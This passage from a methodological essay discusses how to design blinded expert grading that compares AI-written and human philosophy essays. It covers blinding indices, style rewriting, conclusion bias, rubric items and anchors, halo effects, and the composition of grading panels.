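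The sample has 40 AI essays and 80 human ones, so a single percentage can mislead. Suppose graders make one guess about each essay.

| Pattern of guesses | AI essays guessed correctly | Human essays guessed correctly | Index, AI essays | Index, human essays | All guesses correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some real ability | 28 of 40 | 56 of 80 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 70% |
| Always "human" | 0 of 40 | 80 of 80 | −1 | 1 | 67% |
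| "AI" three times in four | 30 of 40 | 20 of 80 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 42% |

Graders who always guess "human" are right 67% of the time only because there are twice as many human essays as AI essays. Adding the two indices makes this clear, because the sum is 0.8 for the graders with some real ability and 0 for the other two patterns, in which the guesses don't depend on who wrote the essay.

Muñoz Laguna and colleagues list 0.2 and 0.3 as cutoffs for acceptable blinding, but they call these cutoffs ad hoc and prefer that researchers report the index with its margin of error. With only 40 guesses, an index of 0.4 for the AI essays would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.7.

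Calculating the index for each grader is also useful, since a panel's average could hide one person who spots nearly every AI essay. In *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back possible?*, a trial with Swiss graduate students, one assessor answered "don't know" every time, which made the index impossible to calculate. Requiring a guess avoids this problem, and graders can still use a confidence rating to show that they are unsure.

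### When the quality of a text causes the guess

Suppose now that the graders with some real ability also gave these scores out of 10.

| Source | Average score when guessed AI | Average score when guessed human | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI essays | 5.8 (28 essays) | 7.2 (12 essays) | 6.2 |
| Human essays | 5.8 (24 essays) | 7.2 (56 essays) | 6.8 |

Human essays score 0.6 points higher than AI essays overall, but the two score the same when graders guess the same source for both. Essays of either kind score 1.4 points lower when graders guess that AI wrote them than when they guess that a human did.

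Graders may have taken 1.4 points off any essay they suspected AI had written. The human essays would then lead only because of this bias, since graders suspected more of the AI essays. Alternatively, graders may have scored every essay fairly and then assumed that AI had written the weak ones. In that case, the human lead is real, and adjusting the scores for the guesses would wrongly remove it.

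Philosophers' comments suggest that perceived quality affects guesses about whether AI wrote a text. In Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), Kenny Easwaran describes submissions that set up a formalism and never use it, or promise an argument that never comes. Daniel Greco, who has seen suspected AI papers as both an editor and a referee, writes in the same discussion that he has never thought a paper was both good and probably AI-written. The papers that strike him as AI-written go on for pages saying very little or have other serious faults. He may be right about these papers, but he might not have noticed a good paper written by AI.

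Readers can also suspect human authors of using AI. The Times Higher Education opinion piece *Authors, reviewers and editors should not be left to endure AI anxiety* describes reviewers who disagree about whether AI wrote a legitimate paper, and warns that fluent prose by someone writing in a second language may now look suspicious. If graders mark down human essays that look suspicious, the average human grade will fall too.

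The reasons graders give for their guesses help to separate the two explanations. "The reply doesn't answer the objection" is a complaint about quality, while "too many dashes" is not. But graders may not know what influenced them, so an experiment would provide better evidence. The researchers could give the same essays to new graders and label each one "AI" or "human" at random. Essays with different labels would then be equally good on average, so any difference in scores would be due to the labels. This deceives the graders, who should be told afterwards. To avoid false labels, the researchers could instead tell one group the true sources, keep another group blind, and compare the gap between AI and human scores in the two groups.

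No published experiment of this kind on philosophers seems to exist, so the size of any penalty for AI authorship is unknown. Journal decisions don't show its size either. *time for slow philosophy* reports that, at one academic journal, about 3% of submissions with high AI-detector scores received an invitation to revise and resubmit, a third of the rate for other submissions. The submissions with high scores may simply have been worse.

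People might also read a text less carefully if they know AI wrote it. One commenter on Daily Nous used to assume that a difficult passage by a human author would make sense with enough effort, but lost that trust when Claude had written the passage. Much good philosophy is hard to follow at first, so a grader who has lost that trust might dismiss as confused an argument they would have worked through if they thought a colleague had written it.

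### Rewriting every text in one style

A more drastic way to blind graders is to have a language model rewrite all the texts in one style. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) did this with proposals for computer science research in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*. Their 79 expert reviewers scored proposals by researchers and by an AI system, all in the same template and style. In a small separate test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI proposals from the human ones were right 50% of the time. To make sure the rewriting hadn't changed the content, Si checked every human proposal against the original.

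Russell and colleagues paraphrased only the AI articles, and the majority vote of the frequent users in their study was still right about every article. Si and colleagues may have got a different result because they also rewrote the human proposals, so that everything sounded like AI.

If graders confuse polish with quality, rewriting the essays so that all are equally polished could make the comparison fairer, because graders would have to look for differences in the arguments. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says in Marketplace's *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself* (2026) that AI gives articles a "sheen" even though "the underlying argument isn't quite there."

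But the wording of a philosophical essay is often part of its argument. If an author calls a belief "unjustified" throughout and the rewriting model sometimes substitutes "irrational" for variety, the essay conflates two claims. The model may also add a premise that the author forgot, hiding a mistake that graders should have caught. These risks are lower for research proposals written to a template.

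Asking the human authors to approve the new versions is a weak safeguard. Schwitzgebel points out on Daily Nous that people easily accept a word that is only approximately right once it is on the page, and that even experts don't know everything that guides their choice of words. The AI essays would also have no author who could object to a change.

Rewriting a text may not hide its source, either. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave language models only the titles and abstracts of papers, with five experts in the field as possible authors. Even without clues from style or citations, the models narrowed the five to a few plausible candidates. Desai and colleagues used stories that people had written in their own words from an AI system's ideas, and Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to AI 98% of the time. Human graders may not be able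 to do this, but the result shows that rewording doesn't remove every trace of the source.

Researchers should usually make punctuation, layout and references uniform without changing the wording. They can then rewrite perhaps 20 of the essays and give the original and rewritten versions to different graders. If rewriting changes how AI essays score relative to human ones, either style was affecting the scores or the rewriting changed the arguments. A philosopher would have to compare the two versions of each essay to find out which.

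*Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic texts before and after professional human editing and found that some AI detectors were more likely to flag the edited versions. Researchers checking whether their human authors used AI should therefore run the detector on the submitted essays before editing them.

### Whether authorship is evidence of quality

Schwitzgebel's July 2026 argument in Daily Nous is an objection to hiding the author at all. He agrees that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But readers have limited time and can't fully assess work even slightly outside their specialty, so they need what he calls evidence about evidence, signs that a text's reasoning deserves their attention. He counts human authorship as one such sign because he thinks experts reason better than language models and choose their words with more sensitivity to the subject. He concludes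 that journals should reject AI-written submissions, though not every use of AI in research.

The shortage of attention is real. *time for slow philosophy* reports that, judging by detector scores, more than 40% of one journal's recent submissions were written entirely or in significant part by AI. Schwitzgebel's claim that experts write better than AI systems is easier to dispute, and one of the first commenters disputed it. Dale E. Miller argued instead that publication in *Ethics* is already such strong evidence of a paper's quality that it may hardly matter whether a human wrote it. Another commenter replied that papers vary a great deal even in top journals, so the author's identity still helps. But it helps only readers who know the author's work, so Miller's point holds for unfamiliar authors.

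Peter Singer, a co-editor of the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, takes the opposite view of what journals should do, speaking for himself rather than the journal. In *Why Reject the Best?*, which Project Syndicate published in November 2026, he argues that journals exist to advance knowledge by publishing the best work in their field. They ask reviewers to filter out weak arguments, unanswered objections and papers that say little that is new. If the best reviewers agree that an AI-written article meets the standard, he sees no reason to reject it. Contributors who pass off AI work as their own misrepresent their achievement, so Singer would have them state whether they were the author, a co-author, the person who wrote the prompt, or only the person who submitted the article. The journal would print this statement beside a detector's estimate of how much of the article AI wrote.

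In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, Schuklenk (2026) also argues editors should judge the work and leave questions of credit to employers and funders. He would hold the person who submits a paper accountable for it, whoever or whatever wrote it.

Singer admits that his proposal relies on detectors staying ahead of software that disguises AI prose. A ban on AI-written work has the same weakness. Eli Alshanetsky, another commenter on Daily Nous, warns that without a public way to verify authorship, editors would have to rely on authors' promises and their own hunches. Singer also suspects that resistance to AI-written papers comes partly from human pride. This may be true of some critics, but it doesn't answer Schwitzgebel, whose argument depends on how good the papers are likely to be and how little time people have to read them.

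Schwitzgebel mainly asks which texts deserve attention before anyone has assessed them, while Singer asks what a journal should do after reviewers have found a text excellent. Much of both arguments is compatible, since Singer's labels would still let readers favor human authors. But they conflict over who should do the reviewing. Singer's policy requires someone to read the AI submissions, and at a journal where these are 40% of the total, that takes time from other papers.

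Blind grading measures how good a text is when someone reads it with care. Graders have agreed to read every text, so they don't need the author's name to decide what to read. The grades also bear on Schwitzgebel's argument. If human essays average 7 out of 10 and AI essays average 5, a reader with time for only one has good reason to pick the human one. If both average 7, human authorship is a much weaker reason to choose an essay.

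## Writing a rubric that scores rigor rather than agreement

Graders can still see an essay's conclusion when the author's name is removed. A utilitarian grading an attack on utilitarianism will quickly know that they disagree with it. The rubric has to get that grader to score how well the essay is argued, and the researchers need a way to check whether the grader did so.

### How experts score conclusions they like

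Psychologists have tested for conclusion bias by asking experts to review made-up research. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, invited 75 referees to assess a short report on a fictitious experiment, and 67 did. He recruited them from the guest reviewers of a journal that promoted behaviorist psychology, including the use of rewards to change behavior. The supposed experiment tested whether rewarding children for solving puzzles makes them lose interest once the rewards stop, as critics of behaviorism claimed.

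All the referees read the same introduction and methods. Some saw results suggesting that rewards do no such harm. For others, Mahoney swapped the labels and data of two groups of children, so that rewards seemed to do the harm the critics described. Another group saw no results. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 0 to 6.

| What the referees scored | Results that suited behaviorism | Results that did not | No results shown |
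|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Methodology | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

Referees scored the same methodology 1.8 points lower when the results were unwelcome. Referees who saw no results recommended the report about as favorably as those who saw welcome ones, so the bias in the recommendations looks more like a penalty for unwelcome results than a bonus for welcome ones.

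A typing error in the report gave Mahoney an unplanned test of whether referees catch mistakes. The report said that eight children had been divided into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 25% of the referees who read congenial results pointed this out, against 71% of those who read uncongenial ones. The mistake was real, so the problem lies with the referees who liked the results and missed it.

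Each group had only 12 to 14 referees, and the difference in methodology scores barely reached statistical significance. Mahoney also inferred the referees' opinions from the journal they reviewed for rather than asking them. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarizes a larger trial in medicine, in which 210 reviewers for two orthopedic journals read versions of a paper that differed only in whether it reported a positive finding or no difference. The reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and scored the positive version's methods higher. This shows a preference for positive findings rather than for one's own opinions, but it confirms that a result can change how experts score the method that produced it.

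In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) asked parapsychologists and skeptics to assess a report of a ganzfeld experiment, a telepathy test in which a "receiver" tries to identify an image that a "sender" in another room is looking at. According to Ersby (2013), in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*, he sent materials to 195 parapsychologists and 131 skeptics, and 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the skeptics replied. Koehler varied both the quality of the procedures and whether the result favored telepathy. Both groups gave higher ratings to reports that agreed with their views. The effect was larger among the skeptics, but Ersby notes that this difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10), so it is weak evidence that either group is fairer than the other.

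In a separate experiment, Koehler gave advanced science students weak or strong beliefs about fictitious issues, then showed them studies of those issues. The students with strong beliefs showed more bias. MacCoun (1998) reviews later work in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* and finds the effect robust among people with extreme views but hard to reproduce among moderates. This makes it harder to choose philosophers to grade essays, because the specialists who know a debate best have often spent years defending one side.

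Philosophers grade arguments rather than experiments, and the closest evidence on how people grade arguments comes from members of the public. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann asked people what they believed about eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and then had them rate an argument for each claim. The good arguments offered statistics or causal explanations, while the bad ones relied on faults such as circular reasoning or appeals to tradition. Participants rated the good arguments higher. But *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that agreement with the claim affected the ratings roughly three times as much as the quality of the argument did.

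Philosophers would probably do better than that. They are used to assessing arguments for views they reject, and few would miss a circular argument. But the scientists in these experiments also had relevant training, and it did not make them neutral. *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion* presents its results, from an online experiment with 711 psychologists, as further evidence of the same bias. A study with philosophers as graders should therefore assume some conclusion bias and try to measure it.

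### Splitting one mark into items

If graders give each essay a single mark out of 10, nobody can tell whether a 4 means that the argument is invalid or that the grader finds its main premise absurd. A rubric can include separate scores for the argument's validity and the plausibility of its main premise.

| Item | What the grader asks |
|---|---|
| Validity | If the premises were true, would the conclusion follow? |
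| Support for premises | Does the essay give reasons that should count with someone who doubts its premises? |
| Engagement with the best reply | Does it state and answer the strongest reply an opponent could make? |
| Accuracy about the literature | Do the authors it discusses hold the views it attributes to them? |
| Originality | Does it offer an argument, distinction or example that specialists don't already know? |
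| Importance | If the argument succeeds, how much should it change the debate? |

The list could be longer (LMCA has seven rating dimensions), but each extra item takes up more of the graders' time and patience.

A grader's own views should have little effect on scores for validity and accuracy, because the grader can usually check both. Those views can have more effect on scores for importance. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people to state a belief about a study's outcome before reading a report of it. When the report confirmed the belief, they rated the methodology higher and the results more important and more interesting. Mahoney's referees, by contrast, gave nearly the same scores for the relevance of the topic whatever the results were. A rubric item on the importance of the question may therefore be less affected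 by graders' views than one on the importance of the answer, but researchers would learn less from it about what the essay achieved.

A carelessly worded rubric item can score agreement directly. In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans*, Adewumi, Liwicki and colleagues (2026) collected short counterarguments that master's students in a text-mining course wrote in reply to AI-written arguments on topics such as whether humans have an innate capacity for language. One of the six items on the scoring sheet was whether "the argument or position is correct." A grader who rejects the position can hardly agree that it is correct, however well the student defended it. That item may be harmless where a textbook settles the matter, but it would be a bad choice for philosophy.

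Even a well-worded item leaves graders to decide what a 5 or an 8 means. Anchors, short descriptions attached to the scores, reduce the guesswork. An item on engagement with the best reply might use the following anchors.

| Score | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | The essay considers no reply to its argument. |
| 3–4 | It considers a reply but misstates it, or picks one that no informed opponent would make. |
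| 5–6 | It states a real reply fairly but overlooks a stronger, well-known one, or it answers by repeating the original argument. |
| 7–8 | It states the strongest well-known reply in terms an opponent would accept and gives a new reason against it, but an obvious follow-up remains. |
| 9–10 | It answers the follow-up too, or strengthens the reply before answering it. |

None of these anchors contains the word "convincing." A grader can see that an essay answers a follow-up even if the answer doesn't persuade them. Graders may still disagree about which reply is strongest, since each side tends to favor its own. Before anyone writes an essay, the philosophers who write the prompts can help by asking a defender of each position to list the replies they consider strongest. Graders would use the list as a guide, and should also give credit to an essay that finds and answers a better reply.

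Telling graders to score competence rather than agreement, as Bentham's Bulldog proposes, may not achieve much. MacCoun describes a 1985 experiment by Charles Lord and colleagues in which telling people to be unbiased failed to remove their bias, but telling them to consider how they would have judged the same study if its results had been the opposite succeeded. A philosophy rubric could similarly have graders ask, before scoring the support for a premise, whether they would accept the same kind of support for a conclusion they reject.

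### One objection scored by a utilitarian and a Kantian

Consider this short objection to utilitarianism:

> A crime has enraged a town. Five people will die in a riot unless the sheriff hangs an innocent stranger whom the crowd blames. According to utilitarianism, the right act is the one with the best total outcome, so it requires the hanging. But it is wrong to hang an innocent person, even to save five others. So utilitarianism is false. A utilitarian may reply that the truth would come out and destroy trust in the courts. But we can suppose it never comes out.

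A utilitarian gives an AI-written paper a single overall mark of 4 out of 10, and a Kantian, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, gives it 8. Both then score the paper on each item of the rubric.

| Item | Utilitarian | Kantian | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Support for premises | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Engagement with the best reply | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Accuracy about the literature | 7 | 7 | 0 |
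| Originality | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Importance | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Average | 5.2 | 6.5 | 1.3 |

The graders agree that the conclusion follows, that the objection describes a standard form of utilitarianism fairly, and that it is familiar to philosophy students. They almost agree about the reply. The objection addresses the worry about trust in the courts but leaves out the stronger response that we developed our horror at such hangings in a world where secrets get out, so it may mislead us about a case where they can't. Under the anchors, an essay with that omission scores 5 or 6, whichever theory the grader accepts.

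The Kantian and the utilitarian disagree about the premise that the hanging is wrong, which the objection supports only with the reader's reaction. The Kantian thinks this is enough, since few moral claims are more obvious. The utilitarian thinks it assumes what the two sides dispute. They also disagree about how much the objection would matter if it succeeded. The utilitarian thinks it would only push people toward a version of utilitarianism that assesses general rules instead of single acts, while the Kantian thinks it would show that consequences are not all that matters.

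The gap between the two graders has fallen from 4 points to 1.3 because the average now includes four items on which they had little to disagree about. They are still 4 points apart on support for premises, as they were with a single mark, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that the items made them fairer. The items do show where the graders disagree. If utilitarians and Kantians both give an AI system's objections good scores for validity, the researchers can report that without settling which moral theory is true.

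### Measuring conclusion bias

Researchers can start by recording each grader's view of every claim before sending out any essays. For the sample study of 40 prompts, this means 40 short questions, with answers from "accept" to "reject" and an option for no view. The timing matters because a good essay may change a grader's mind. If researchers asked afterward, a grader who was persuaded by an essay and gave it a 9 would seem to have favored it for defending a view they already held.

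People who have just stated an opinion may feel that they are supposed to grade by it. Deans-Browne and Singmann tested this by having half their participants state their beliefs first and the other half rate the arguments first. Hedrih reports that the order did not seem to affect the ratings. Philosophers may be more anxious to look consistent, so collecting their views a few weeks before they grade would still be sensible.

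Recorded views alone can mislead, however. Graders may give higher scores to essays they agree with because they agree with the claims that have the best arguments. Commissioning one essay for a thesis and one against it helps with this.

MacCoun describes the model for this design, a 1979 experiment by Lord and colleagues. They showed two invented studies to each of 48 students, 24 who favored capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. One study suggested that the death penalty deters murder, and the other suggested that it doesn't. One compared different states, while the other compared the same states before and after a change in the law. For half of the students, the researchers swapped which method went with which result. Students preferred the study that supported their side regardless of its method, so the method could not explain their preference.

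The same author or AI system could write one essay for taking one box in Newcomb's problem and another for taking both boxes. Philosophers from each camp would then score both essays.

| Graders | Essay for taking one box | Essay for taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Those who would take one box | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| Those who would take both boxes | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Average | 6.3 | 6.1 |

Each essay scores 1.2 points higher with graders who share its conclusion. If only one-boxers had graded, the essay for taking one box would have led by 1.4 points, and nobody could have told how much of that lead was bias. With graders from both camps, its lead is 0.2 points.

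The table also shows why it helps to pair graders of opposed views. When every text gets the same number of scores from supporters and opponents of its conclusion, conclusion bias raises or lowers all the scores about equally, so it doesn't distort the comparison between AI and human work. This pairing is easy to arrange for Newcomb's problem, on which philosophers are divided, but much harder for a question such as whether an external world exists, where a panel might contain no skeptics.

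Pairing graders can't show which side is being unfair. MacCoun points out that when two groups of judges disagree, either or both could be wrong. Perhaps the one-boxers score every essay on its merits and all of the bias comes from the two-boxers. Agreement doesn't rule out bias either. Mahoney observes that referees might agree perfectly because they share the same prejudices. Twelve consequentialists could give an attack on consequentialism the same low score, and the panel would rate as excellent on the usual agreement statistics.

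### How far the bias could distort a comparison

Suppose that texts average 6.8 out of 10 when the grader agrees with their conclusions and 5.6 when the grader doesn't, and that the paired essays confirm that this difference is bias. The bias is then 1.2 points. Suppose also that the authors chose their own theses, and that 80% of the AI texts but only 50% of the human texts match the views of the people who grade them. If the two sets are equally good, their averages will be

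AI texts: 0.8 × 6.8 + 0.2 × 5.6 = 6.56

Human texts: 0.5 × 6.8 + 0.5 × 5.6 = 6.20

The AI texts lead by 0.36 points without being any better. More generally,

spurious lead = bias × (share of AI texts that match − share of human texts that match)

which here is 1.2 × 0.3. In the sample study, the AI system averaged 6.5 and the published philosophers 7.0. If 0.36 of the AI system's average had come from picking popular conclusions, its real deficit would have been 0.86 points instead of 0.5.

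A bias of 1.2 points is not an extreme assumption. It covers 13% of the range from 1 to 10, whereas the difference in Mahoney's methodology scores covered 30% of his scale. A bias covering 30% of the 1-to-10 range would be 2.7 points, and the spurious lead would be 0.81 points.

An AI system could easily match its graders' views more often than human authors do. It has learned from what philosophers have written and may favor positions that many of them hold, while a human author who wants to publish has a reason to defend something surprising. A system told to be bold could instead match the graders' views less often. The researchers can use the views they recorded to calculate how often each group's papers match the graders' views, then subtract the spurious lead, but the accuracy of this correction depends on their estimate of the bias. If the bias could plausibly be from 0.6 to 1.8 points,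 the correction could be from 0.18 to 0.54 points.

It is better to design a study so that it doesn't need the correction. In the sample study, all three essays on each prompt defend the same conclusion, so the shares are equal and the formula gives zero. A contest in which entrants choose their own theses may still need it.

### Whether rigor can be separated from agreement

A philosopher might object that all of this treats good judgment as a bias. An argument depends on its premises, so judging whether they are plausible is part of assessing it. The utilitarian who gives the sheriff objection a low score for support believes, after years of thought, that reactions to strange cases are poor evidence about morality. Setting this belief aside would make their grading worse. Someone with good reason to think a conclusion false also has good reason to suspect a mistake in any argument for it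 and to read that argument more closely, as Mahoney's referees did with a paper that did contain a mistake.

A reply can be drawn from MacCoun's review. In Bayesian reasoning, a person's confidence in a hypothesis after seeing evidence depends on their prior confidence and on how strongly the evidence bears on the hypothesis. People may reasonably start with different levels of confidence and so reach different verdicts, but this doesn't entitle them to different estimates of how strong the evidence is.

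Suppose a utilitarian is 80% confident in utilitarianism (odds of 4 to 1), a Kantian is 20% confident in it (odds of 1 to 4), and both think the sheriff objection should halve those odds. The utilitarian ends at 2 to 1, or 67%, and the Kantian at 1 to 8, or 11%. They still disagree about utilitarianism as much as before, but they agree on how strong the objection is. A rubric should therefore have graders judge how far an argument ought to move a reasonable reader, not whether it refutes its target.

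This answers much of the objection, because graders often mark down an argument simply for failing to change their minds. In *Bias in the evaluation of psychology studies*, participants read identical abstracts, one presented as neuroscience and the other as parapsychology. They rated the neuroscience version as more valid and reliable, and their ratings of the parapsychology version rose with their own belief in the paranormal. A reader who doubts telepathy may reasonably doubt the finding, but that seems a weaker reason to rate the same procedure as less reliable.

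The reply is incomplete. The utilitarian may say that the sheriff objection should carry little weight because it rests on a reaction to a strange case. That judgment about the strength of the evidence is also a large part of why they are a utilitarian. MacCoun notes that philosophers and statisticians dispute the Bayesian framework, and that much of the research locates bias in people's estimates of how strong evidence is. So the utilitarian's low estimate could be a principled view about method or ordinary conclusion bias with a respectable explanation.

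Comparing ratings of matched arguments for opposing conclusions can help distinguish rigor from agreement. Deans-Browne and Singmann wrote arguments for left-leaning and right-leaning conclusions using essentially the same sentences in a different order. Participants gave higher ratings to the versions that matched their own politics, which no principle about evidence could justify.

The mirror case for the sheriff objection is an objection to Kant, who held that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. Both are arguments that a theory is false because it requires something in a strange case that any decent person would recoil from. A utilitarian who distrusts such reactions should give both objections a low score for support. If they give the sheriff objection 3 and the murderer objection 7, they are applying that distrust only when it suits them. The same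 test works on a Kantian who scores them the other way around. The match isn't perfect, because many Kantians deny that their theory forbids the lie and can fairly mark the murderer objection down for that. A study would therefore need to look for a pattern across several mirrored pairs.

Researchers can also record the disagreement outside the score by asking graders how plausible they find the weakest premise. The utilitarian might answer 2 and the Kantian 9, and after recording that, they might move their scores for support to 4 and 5. Some difference would probably remain, because a rubric can't specify how much weight an intuition deserves without taking a philosophical side. The study should then report the utilitarians' and the Kantians' scores separately, since an average of the two may not match any grader's view of the essay.

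### When all the items move together

Separate rubric items are useful only if graders score them separately. The halo effect is the tendency to let a general impression influence every particular judgment, so that an essay with a charming opening also gets good marks for its logic. Among the referees who read Mahoney's clear-cut results, methodology scores and recommendations had a correlation of 0.94. Mahoney suggests a halo effect as a possible explanation but notes that the direction of influence is unknown, and a referee who thinks the methods are bad ought to recommend rejection. The congenial and uncongenial results also pushed both scores up or down together, which would raise the correlation even if each referee had scored the two independently.

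Adewumi and colleagues collected nine sets of scores for each of 35 student counterarguments, from six AI judges, a teacher and two fellow students. They averaged each scorer's marks for logic and for correctness across all the texts, and found a correlation of 0.919 between the nine pairs of averages. This shows that scorers who were generous about logic were also generous about correctness. It isn't evidence of a halo effect, because a lenient teacher who averages 4.5 on both items and a strict one who averages 2.5 on both would produce the same pattern, even if neither gave the more logical essays higher marks for correctness.

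Some of those averages reflect little judgment. All three versions of ChatGPT averaged exactly 3 out of 5 for correctness, and one returned a comment describing 3 as a neutral default for criteria that require a human reader. Without these three versions, the correlation among the remaining six scorers falls to about 0.77.

To detect a halo effect, researchers have to compare scores text by text. Suppose two philosophers score the same 40 essays for support and originality. The first philosopher's support scores correlate at 0.8 with their own originality scores, but at only 0.3 with the second philosopher's. The 0.3 correlation suggests that well-supported essays do tend to be more original, since no single person's impression could have produced it. The extra 0.5 is probably mostly halo, although part of it could come from the first philosopher's theoretical sympathies affecting both scores.

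Researchers can reduce the effect by having graders score every essay on one item before moving to the next item. Graders then have to reread each essay, which is manageable at 800 words but impractical for full articles. Researchers can also divide the items among graders, so that one person's enthusiasm for an essay can't raise all of its scores. A historian might check the claims about Kant while someone else checks the logic.

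If the item scores still rise and fall together after that, the researchers may wonder whether to use a single overall mark instead. One bad step can make a philosophical argument fail completely, and an average of items can hide this. An essay with 2 for validity and 8 for everything else averages 7.0, the same as the published philosophers in the sample study, although its main argument doesn't work. An essay with one superb idea and ordinary execution might get 10 for originality and 5 for the rest, an average of 5.8, although many editors would prefer it to a flawless essay that says nothing new. Changing the weights would help one essay and hurt another. A grader who gives an overall mark can consider how the virtues and faults of the particular essay combine.

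But an overall mark is the most vulnerable to conclusion bias, because the grader never has to say what was wrong. Researchers can sensibly collect both, with graders scoring the items first so that they look for specific faults before they reach a verdict. The overall mark need not equal the average of the item scores. The researchers can reverse the order for a few graders to see whether it affects the scores.

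Researchers should also name the overall mark as the main result before grading begins. With six items and an overall mark, an AI system has seven chances to come out ahead, and someone will be tempted to report the best one. The item scores can then explain the main result. A tie on the overall mark could mean that the AI essays matched the philosophers' on every item, or that they were more accurate but less original. A philosopher deciding whether to use such a system would want to know which.

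## Assembling the panel and measuring how far it agrees

Two studies could use the same essays and rubric and still get different results because they recruited different philosophers. Researchers therefore have to decide who grades which essay and then measure how far the graders agree.

### Who counts as an expert

An expert on an essay is roughly someone a journal would ask to referee it. For an essay on Newcomb's problem, that means a philosopher who has published on decision theory, not just one with a doctorate in philosophy. Specialists are hardest to replace for judging originality and accuracy, because a grader has to know the literature to see that an argument is old or that it misdescribes a rival's view. A philosopher from another area can usually check validity just as well, and may question a premise that specialists have stopped noticing.

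In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analyzed 89,284 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders and found about 15% more disagreement among reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject than among generalists. They had predicted that the specialists would agree more. The funders didn't assign reviewers at random, so the specialists may have received applications that were harder to judge, but the result doesn't support the idea that hiring specialists is enough to get agreement.

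It may work better to have the same few specialists read everything in their area. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) describes a trial of this arrangement for grant proposals. With an average of 4.3 readers per proposal, the readers' combined ratings of the researchers reached a reliability of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. That figure does not cover ratings of the proposals themselves, and it is probably easier to agree about someone's publication record than about an argument.

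High agreement isn't always a good sign. Bornmann and colleagues quote one author who says that too much agreement means some reviewers are redundant, and another who says that a panel with low agreement may be highly competent because its members hold many views of what good research is. A study that claims to report what philosophers think of AI-written essays needs graders from the main schools of philosophy. It should also report how many philosophers it invited and how many accepted, since volunteers may be unusually enthusiastic about AI or hostile to it.

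For the sample study of 120 essays (40 prompts with three essays each), the researchers might recruit 24 philosophers, three from each of the eight areas. Each essay would go to two specialists and two generalists, balanced where possible between supporters and opponents of its conclusion. Each grader would score ten essays in their own area and ten outside it, which would take about five hours at fifteen minutes an essay.

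### Practice scoring and independent scores

Before the study starts, all 24 graders can score the same five practice essays and compare results. A philosopher who gives a 9 to essays that everyone else gives a 6 will find out in time to adjust. The discussion should be about what the rubric's anchors mean, because graders who discuss which arguments are good could learn to copy the organizers' tastes.

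Practice probably won't remove most of the disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues mention a Norwegian funder where a single reviewer's reliability was still only 0.29 after an intervention meant to raise it.

Once the real grading begins, graders should work alone and submit their scores before they discuss any essay. If three graders talk first and then all give a 7, the three scores may reflect only one opinion.

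Researchers can also ask graders to predict each other's scores. In Daily Nous' *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They're Reviewing* (2023), Richard Yetter Chappell suggests that referees say whether they expect most other experts to share their verdict. Suppose a grader gives an essay 3 while the others give it 7. If the grader expected the 7s, they probably hold an unusual view and know it. If they expected 3s, either they or the others may have missed something, and the researchers should look at the essay again.

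### Telling a severe grader from a weak essay

Hesselberg and colleagues use Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein's classification of disagreement. *Level noise* is some people's tendency to score everything higher or lower than others do. *Pattern noise* is a person's particular reaction to certain cases, such as a utilitarian's low opinion of arguments from intuition. *Occasion noise* is the difference between the scores one person would give the same text on different days.

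Level noise, the variation caused by some reviewers being tougher than others, can be large. Bedford Lab's *reproducible peer review* summarizes a study of two scientific conferences where panels of 14 or 16 reviewers rated each abstract. Differences between the abstracts explained 11% to 15% of the variation in scores, and differences in the reviewers' toughness explained 27% to 32%. If each abstract had gone to only one reviewer, its score would have depended more on the reviewer than on the abstract.

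Researchers can correct for severity if graders overlap. Suppose that three graders each score two of three essays.

| Essay | Grader P | Grader Q | Grader R | Average | Average after adding 2 to Q's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | – | 7 | 8 |
| B | – | 5 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 7 | – | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Essays A and C have the same average score. But Q scored 2 points below P on essay A and 2 points below R on essay B, while P and R agreed on essay C, so Q seems to be a harsh grader. Correcting for this puts essay A a point ahead of essay C, which Q didn't grade. A real study would use a statistical model to make the same comparison across hundreds of scores, because a single 2-point gap could easily be chance.

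The correction works only if chains of shared essays connect all the graders. If three ethicists scored all the ethics essays and nothing else, and gave them low marks, nobody could tell whether the essays were weak or the ethicists were strict. The generalists in the sample study solve this problem, because an ethicist who also scores ten essays in other areas can be compared with the graders there. The researchers should also vary which graders are paired together.

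A simpler plan would be to give each grader the AI system's, the student's and the philosopher's essays on a prompt. A severe grader would then mark all three down equally, which wouldn't affect the differences between them. But a grader who noticed the pattern would know that AI had written one in every three essays, which would weaken the blinding.

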